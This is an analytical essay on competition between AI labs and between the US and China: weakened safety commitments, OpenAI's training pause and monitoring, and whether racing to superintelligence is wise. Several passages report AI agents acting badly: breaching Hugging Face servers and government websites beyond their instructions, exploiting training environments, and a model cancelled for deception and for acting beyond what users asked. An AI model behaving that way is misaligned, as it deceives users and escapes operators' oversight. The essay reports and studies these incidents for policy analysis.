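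Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are a month apart, and only two of the three rivals have good safeguards. Anthropic then has no commitment to delay, even though the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model is highest in close races. Each additional rival also makes it less likely that all of them are careful, so the promise to delay is less likely to apply as the field grows.

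Anthropic says it withdrew a safety commitment partly because of competition, though it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This still counts as a race to the bottom, because such a race can begin when companies lower their standards in response to what rivals might do.

But competition was not Anthropic's only reason. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic pointed to a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". A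 company with no rivals would have met the same obstacles and had to choose between a very long pause and a weaker rule. Rivals make the pause more expensive, but they are also a convenient explanation for a company that might have wanted the revenue anyway.

The new policy changed what Anthropic promised, but the company said it would maintain its existing safeguards. It also added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The loss of trust matters if the labs are in a stag hunt, because rivals have little reason to expect restraint from a company that withdraws a promise before it becomes hard to keep.

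### When companies accepted a delay

Companies have sometimes slowed down despite the same pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff worried that the model could help people make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer so that they would do a good job. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. At the time, the company was competing with several launches and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Amodei called the delay "painful". Anthropic postponed the release despite this pressure, but only by a few days.

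OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its expanded monitoring will continue to use computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run.

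OpenAI paused without waiting for its main rival. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause is therefore evidence that a leading lab will sometimes slow down alone. But it came after an embarrassing attack and, as TechSpot points out, just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI may have been weighing the downsides of pausing against those of being the company that refused to.

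The most prominent case came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which is normally a selling point. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

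A company that cared only about speed would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. But the decision to cancel it was a fairly easy test of whether safety can outweigh competition, partly because OpenAI had other new models to offer. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better flagship.

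The other is that the model's faults would have hurt its own users. A business does not want an agent that deceives it or opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it ignored everyone else. The worry about racing, by contrast, concerns dangers that fall mainly on outsiders and that customers may never notice. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A harder test would be whether a company that was falling behind its competitors would hold back a profitable model that pleased its users but posed a small risk of catastrophe.

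### Has good practice spread?

Anthropic's original policy was based on the theory of a race to the top, in which one company adopts a safeguard and shows that it is affordable. Customers, employees and governments then begin to expect it from every company, and rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. Eventually the practice becomes an industry standard or a law. This works only if companies gain something by being safer than their rivals.

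The market sometimes rewards AI companies for the kinds of safety that customers can see and use. The head of the insurer AIG told Bloomberg Businessweek that he picked Anthropic for a multiyear contract because of its focus on trustworthiness and accuracy in citing sources. An insurer can check citations, but it has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would harm everyone equally.

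Anthropic assessed its own theory in February 2026 and found a mixed record. On the positive side, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and DeepMind published its first in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Some companies have also introduced filters to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, much like the ones Anthropic built to meet Level 3.

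Anthropic's practice of publishing a safety policy seems to have spread to other companies, although governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023, and DeepMind's framework appeared days before another summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. Some companies might have written these policies without Anthropic's example, but the policies' similar structure suggests that at least some borrowed from it.

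The spread of safety frameworks through law is easier to trace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Anthropic helped to pass the two American laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework to explain how its practices matched the Californian and European rules. By then, competitors had to document a practice that one company had started by choice. Legislation explains this better than competition does, because a company must obey a law even if it sees no advantage in being safer than its rivals.

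Other companies mostly adopted the less expensive parts of the original policy. Anthropic reports that it met Level 3 at reasonable cost, and publishing a framework costs even less. Keeping the promise to stop training regardless of what rivals did could have made a company lose its place in the race, and even Anthropic dropped it. The company also admits that its danger thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, and that the American government moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness.

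OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to do so in September, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. Restraint may have spread a little between the companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both reacting to the same attack on Hugging Face, so one did not necessarily influence the other.

### What caused the attack on Hugging Face?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is one case where haste may have made AI more dangerous. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers after OpenAI had received warnings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were using a flaw to reach the open internet. After a second alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI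 also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These findings explain much about how the attack became possible, but not why the people involved let the work continue. They may have felt pressed for time. They may also have misjudged an unfamiliar warning, which also happens in organisations that aren't in a hurry.

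The model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, according to CyberScoop. This counts against the idea that the company was rushing a product to market. Competition could still have played a part, since labs also race to improve the models they use for their own research. OpenAI later estimated from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to the internal work. It would be natural for a firm to start by protecting the systems its customers use, whether or not it had rivals.

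Outside investigators did not settle the question. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, but they studied the agents' behaviour there and not the decisions of OpenAI's managers. METR, where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent inquiries into root causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants these inquiries to include interviews with staff, who could say whether deadlines had played a part.

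OpenAI also admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring within weeks of the attack, so it probably already had the technical means to do so. Cost is a plausible reason it hadn't acted sooner. A monitoring system that adds a fifth to the cost of running a model is an example of the trade-off between safety and speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan modeled. But even a company with no rivals might have declined to pay for monitoring it didn't yet think it needed. Competition had not eased when OpenAI expanded its monitoring, but the attack had changed the company's view of the danger.

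In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta reported similar failures, in which their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. All three companies were racing, but their agents' abilities had also recently jumped, and either could explain why their precautions were inadequate.

### No company without rivals

Researchers can't test whether competition causes carelessness by comparing companies that face it with companies that don't, because every frontier developer has close rivals. University laboratories face less commercial pressure, but they have no frontier models to protect. Comparing one company over time doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because its models, customers, staff and knowledge of the dangers change along with the competition.

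The companies also keep the most useful numbers private. OpenAI says that it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research, and Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Readers can't tell from either phrase whether spending on safety falls when a rival pulls ahead. The companies also don't regularly publish how long they test each model. The public mostly hears about cuts when unhappy employees talk to reporters, and about delays when a company announces them, so any count of either would miss the cases that nobody disclosed.

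Competition is not the only reason AI companies hurry. Investors want a return, and a company needs new products to show in the years before it sells shares. "You can't really fight the market head-on," Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek. Some developers also believe that people will die if progress is delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he feels the urgency personally. A developer who believed this would want to move quickly even without competitors. Investors' impatience is harder to separate from the race, because they are partly paying for a chance to win it.

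Dated records of safety testing would make it easier to tell whether competition shortens it. If a company's safety tests became shorter whenever a rival was about to launch, and longer again when the pressure eased, it would be difficult to attribute the pattern to investors or better software. Outside evaluators with continuing access to several companies could collect those dates without publishing any trade secrets.

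## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

When someone asks American AI companies to slow down, their executives often reply that China would not. This assumes that the Chinese state is in the same race. But two countries can compete in AI without both trying to build superintelligence. They could also both be trying to build it for their own reasons, so that neither would slow down if the other stopped. So there are three separate questions: whether the United States and China compete in AI, whether both want AGI or superintelligence, and whether each acts as it does because of the other.

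The United States and China certainly compete in AI. Their companies sell rival models, and both armed forces want military AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the competition would continue while the two governments talked about the risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But much of this competition is for customers and economic growth, and a country that comes second in putting AI into its factories still gets most of the benefit. Coming second matters far more if superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage and the other country is trying to get it.

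### Two American policies

*Against racing to AGI* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". But the commission can only make recommendations, and Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for such a project depends on assuming that America's adversaries are racing too. The proposal shows what some influential Americans believed about China, but it is not evidence of what China was doing.

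Export controls have had more practical effect. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of advanced chips, which China struggles to make. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to these chips and to the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this policy partly to a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate irreversibly. Officials became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In January 2025, Axios reported, based on conversations with Biden's senior officials, that they had planned each step to stop China from getting ahead in AI. At least some of the officials in charge were racing China to AGI, mostly by slowing China down.

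The Trump administration kept talking about a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, selling chips to China can be a way to win. Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

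In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing. They seem right, because a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it. Sacks's argument makes more sense for a long contest over markets.

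By September 2026, the language had changed again. Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the new name refers to AI in general, so adopting it doesn't show that either country plans to build superintelligence.

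Most of the American money comes from companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, although some of that is unrelated to AI. Several leading American developers say openly that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. There is therefore a race for superintelligence within the United States, whether or not the government has decided to pursue one.

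### China's official aims

American fears that China is racing date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and to "build China's first-mover advantage". In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) showed that line next to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a professor at Cambridge, has since become a prominent critic of the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. His criticism is compatible with his earlier talk. The plan appeared five years before ChatGPT, and a country can want to lead in face recognition, translation and robotics without wanting to build superintelligence.

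Later plans focus more on using AI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to apply AI across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. Writing in the newspaper People's Daily, the government's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which it is much more important to use widely than to have first.

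In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed itself to any specific approach. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may not mean the system that American companies have in mind. Still, the promise goes further than anything in the AI+ Initiative.

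In their 2025 Wire China article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. The government was also loosening its control of the economy, and an April 2025 law promised private companies stronger protection. A state preparing its own Manhattan Project would have more reason to tighten its control over AI companies.

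China's use of AI mostly fits these plans. Burrows (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, gives examples that don't require superintelligence: 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction; more industrial robots than in the rest of the world combined; and 260 hospitals that use DeepSeek's models.

### Ambitious companies with fewer chips

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Transformer argues that their companies invest a fraction of what Western companies spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the difference a little, since Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also reports that the state-owned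 Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI, but that is only about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. Training the largest models requires a great many chips working together, and China's are spread among competing companies. The government would probably have to pool them to match the largest American training runs.

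Some Chinese scientists who want AGI would pursue it differently from the many American developers who expect to reach it by training ever larger models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that scaling up models this way will work, and argues that a true AGI must have a body to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also thinks AGI needs a body.

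It is hard to tell how much of China's restraint is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. China's strengths are its industries, their data and plenty of mid-level talent, so it makes sense to spread AI through the economy. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, likewise attributes the Chinese approach to "both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus".

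Those constraints could ease. Burrows calls chips China's main constraint but notes that the government is spending billions on making its own. Electricity, which limits data centres in many countries, is a Chinese strength. In 2024, China's electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours, compared with about 130 in the United States, and its power stations kept up. If the chip shortage ended, Chinese leaders could choose between putting more AI in factories and seriously trying to build AGI, but most of the evidence about their preferences comes from a period when they had much less choice.

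### "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win"

In *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case against the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the passage "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, China has not been trying to win this one. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

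Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the United States and China will remain rivals in AI for now, but they deny that China is racing to build superintelligence, the technology that would make coming second a catastrophe.

Several specialists on Chinese technology policy have similar views of China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". Graham Webster of Stanford University finds that Chinese discussion contains little of the "epic, messianic narrative" that Americans attach to AGI. Chan thinks Chinese developers are racing, but to make AI more efficient, get more people to use it and build it into physical machines.

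All three are quoted in one Transformer article, and its author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not a random sample of expert opinion. But anyone who reads Chinese can check what the plans contain, and Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They saw none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China was not obviously behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence.

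### Who is reacting to whom?

The United States is reacting to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and American export controls would have no purpose without a Chinese competitor.

China also reacts to the United States, but more to being cut off from American chips than to any American attempt to build superintelligence. It has more reason to fund its own chip industry when it cannot rely on buying chips from abroad. It would probably want AI in its factories and hospitals even if OpenAI and Anthropic closed. Sheehan says the AI+ Initiative is very much in line with how the party imagined AI six years earlier, so the idea predates ChatGPT.

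A race could still develop from this lopsided start. As in the stag hunt in the first section, a player may hurry only because it expects the other to. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The chip controls and Trump's slogans would not reassure a Chinese official trying to work out what the United States wants.

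### Why China's plans may not settle it

In less than two years, American officials went from treating AGI as the decisive technology to dismissing it as a distraction, and then to putting "super intelligence" in the name of a dialogue with China. Chinese leaders could change course as quickly. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025 doubted that AGI was near, but some may have changed their minds, since AI has become far better at mathematics, hacking and AI research since then.

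A government can also hide its aims, as South Africa did with its nuclear weapons. A state that believed it could gain a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason not to announce that it was seeking one. But China's silence alone is not enough to show that it has a hidden programme, because it would also be silent if it had none.

The small gap between the two countries' models is a better reason for concern. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit Zhipu and DeepSeek with matching the performance of leading Western models in 2024. If the Chinese government decided to pursue superintelligence, it could start with companies that are already close to the frontier. It could make that decision within a week, whereas a country without such companies would need years to build them.

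The gap in months between American and Chinese models is easy to misinterpret. It compares released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. The same number of months also represents more progress when AI is improving faster, so the gap in ability can grow while the gap in months stays the same. And a company can stay a few months behind for years without planning to overtake, because following costs less than leading.

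### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is one way to follow a leading developer cheaply. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It costs less because the stronger model's owner has already paid for much of the trial and error. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models.

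On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

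Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the broader claim that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation, though it doesn't address the September accusations. It points out that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and that researchers there publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. Those figures make it hard to believe that Chinese companies can only copy. They are less useful for judging how much any particular model relies on distillation, because a company with excellent researchers may still use it to save time and money.

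How much Chinese companies gain from distillation affects how worrying the small gap is. If they depend heavily on American models' answers, they would find it hard to pull ahead, and their progress would slow if American laboratories stopped or closed off access. If distillation adds only a little, they could keep going by themselves. The accusations are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wants, because a company that hopes to sell a cheap chatbot has just as much reason to distil as one helping its government build superintelligence.

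### What Chinese officials have said since the summit

Chinese officials have been careful with the word "superintelligence" since Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A reporter then asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the Americans' use of "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to 求是网's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a transcript on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi, the spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but that the technology was still developing and all sides could discuss it and seek consensus. The spokesperson politely avoided adopting the new term and kept saying "artificial intelligence", although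 according to the White House, Xi had already accepted "superintelligence".

In November, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, spoke at a dinner in New York that Bessent also attended. Xie wanted the two countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences. In the account by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), only Bessent brought up superintelligence. Xi had called at the summit for AI to stay "under human control", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

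Chinese officials made similar statements before the summit. In June, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). On 14 September, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo was responding to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for a slowdown. In his call, Amodei had also warned that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security.

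All this is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument but is weak evidence for it. China is behind and short of chips, so its diplomats have good reason to condemn the race whether or not their government is taking part.

### What would a Chinese push for superintelligence look like?

Katzke and Futerman argue that China could detect an American superintelligence project by watching its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers. Americans could watch for the same signs in China.

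The clearest sign that China was racing to build superintelligence would be its government taking chips and data-centre space from many companies and giving them to one developer. A government that wanted superintelligence soon, by the American method, would probably do this. A single enormous data centre would be weaker evidence, because it might serve millions of ordinary users. The sales of H200 chips to China offer a small test. If the chips mostly end up running services for shoppers, hospitals and factories, China is probably doing what its plans describe. If officials direct most of them to one laboratory's training runs, that would be hard to reconcile with the AI+ Initiative.

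Another sign would be Chinese companies no longer releasing their best models for download. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download some of theirs, and the Chinese government has supported this because it wins goodwill and encourages developers abroad to build on Chinese AI. A state that expected a decisive advantage from its most capable model would be foolish to give it away, so a government order to stop these releases would be stronger evidence of its aims than any speech. One company's decision to stop would be weaker evidence than an order, since companies can more easily charge for a model that customers cannot download.

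It would also be suspicious if many of China's best AI scientists stopped publishing at about the same time and went to work for the same employer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This shows that the government considers their knowledge valuable, but it might give the same instruction to protect ordinary trade secrets.

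Official language would be evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence if it came with commitments. The Chinese government's 2017 plan set a date for the country to become a world leader in AI. A similar deadline for AGI, with a budget and an agency in charge, would be a significant change from promising to "explore development paths". The word "superintelligence" in a joint statement with the United States would be very weak evidence, because the White House now uses the word for AI in general.

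These signs would be most useful for detecting a Chinese project that followed the American model. If Chinese leaders instead backed Zhu's idea that AGI needs a body, they might pay for robotics laboratories, factories full of sensors and many smaller experiments. Outsiders would find these much harder to distinguish from China's existing industrial policy.

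## Is it safer to win the race than to hold back?

If China began a serious push for superintelligence, many Americans would want the United States to build it first. Some already do, including people who don't think the technology is safe. They argue that it would be least dangerous in the hands of a democracy that is far enough ahead to be careful.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays from June 2024. It goes roughly as follows:

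- Someone will build superintelligence soon. China will make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understand what falling behind on AGI would do to their power.
- The first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and may be able to keep it.
- Victory for an authoritarian country would be a catastrophe, perhaps a permanent one. Soldiers and police sometimes turn against dictators, but robots programmed to obey would not.
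- A country with a comfortable lead can slow down when safety requires it. A country in a close race can't.
- If one side holds back alone, it gives its lead away. An agreement to hold back together would collapse, because either side could gain an overwhelming advantage by secretly breaking it.

The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. In October 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI and use it for "robust military superiority". According to Katzke and Futerman, he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the unrivalled power the United States held after the Soviet Union collapsed that year. Amodei has since also called for pacing AI development, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead.

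### How decisive would coming first be?

Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. If superintelligent AI compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years could give as great an advantage.

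Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons first or by building an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. A defence would face decoys and missiles that change course at random. Even if the defence stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle bombs into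 the country the way criminals smuggle drugs.

An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying each nuclear weapon to have a good chance of destroying them all. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 per cent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance for all of them rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the attacker loses a city. Without a rehearsal, the attacker couldn't be sure whether the chance for each weapon was 99 or 99.9 per cent.

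North Korea shows how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in almost everything else hasn't stopped North Korea from developing more weapons.

But a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power by inventing something nobody has thought of. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows for a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its other defences. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

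Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no plan would protect anyone. A country also couldn't trust its own leaders with such powers, so racing for them would make little sense.

Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that a leader in AI could confidently disarm a nuclear rival. It is weaker against the idea that the leader could gain smaller advantages. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave them intact but let the leader get its way in most other conflicts. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power grid and other infrastructure might be enough for subnuclear dominance. Fearon accepts that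 better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. Coming second could therefore seriously harm the United States without putting it at China's mercy, but that is a much weaker reason to accept a risk of extinction than the prospect of being disarmed would be.

### Winning without a finish line

The space race had a clear end, because one country put people on the Moon first. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race for military AI has no such end. A leader stays ahead only until its rival catches up, unless it conquers the rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research and keeps watch over it, or threatens it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think American politicians should say so if they mean one of these things by winning.

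Aschenbrenner describes the race ending in a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous technology. This is gentler than conquest, but China would have reason to accept only because it had no hope of winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could reach that point without China attacking first.

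A lead that depends on ideas is also hard to keep. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Arbel and Tokson point out that rivals learned from the release alone that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. OpenAI had earlier overtaken Google using the transformer, a design for language models that Google's researchers published in 2017.

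Western companies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because both depend on huge factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI also depends partly on factories and skills like these, so a country with more chips and electricity could keep an advantage even after its ideas had leaked. Arbel and Tokson see building up chips and electricity as the best route to a lasting lead, but that depends on industrial policy and doesn't require skipping safety tests.

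Spies could erase a lead much faster. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state hackers. In 2025, most experts put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is too weak and wants the laboratories secured at once. Until they are, China may steal the research of an American company that races ahead.

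The best argument that the leader would stay ahead is that AI could improve itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would need exponential growth, which they think shortages of hardware and electricity will probably prevent. But even exponential growth wouldn't be enough by itself. Two countries that improve at the same exponential rate stay the same number of months apart, and the advantage those months give depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A short lead is therefore most likely to be decisive when progress is so fast that people have almost no time to check what they are building.

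### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if it is true, a country would have to get past three dangers to win: a war with its rivals, a loss of control over its AI, and a seizure of power at home.

War is likely because a rival that believed the assumption would see its own survival at stake. The United States could avoid provoking an attack in three ways, and each has a problem:

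- China might not realise how important superintelligence was. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might hide its project. But a project of that size would be hard to conceal.
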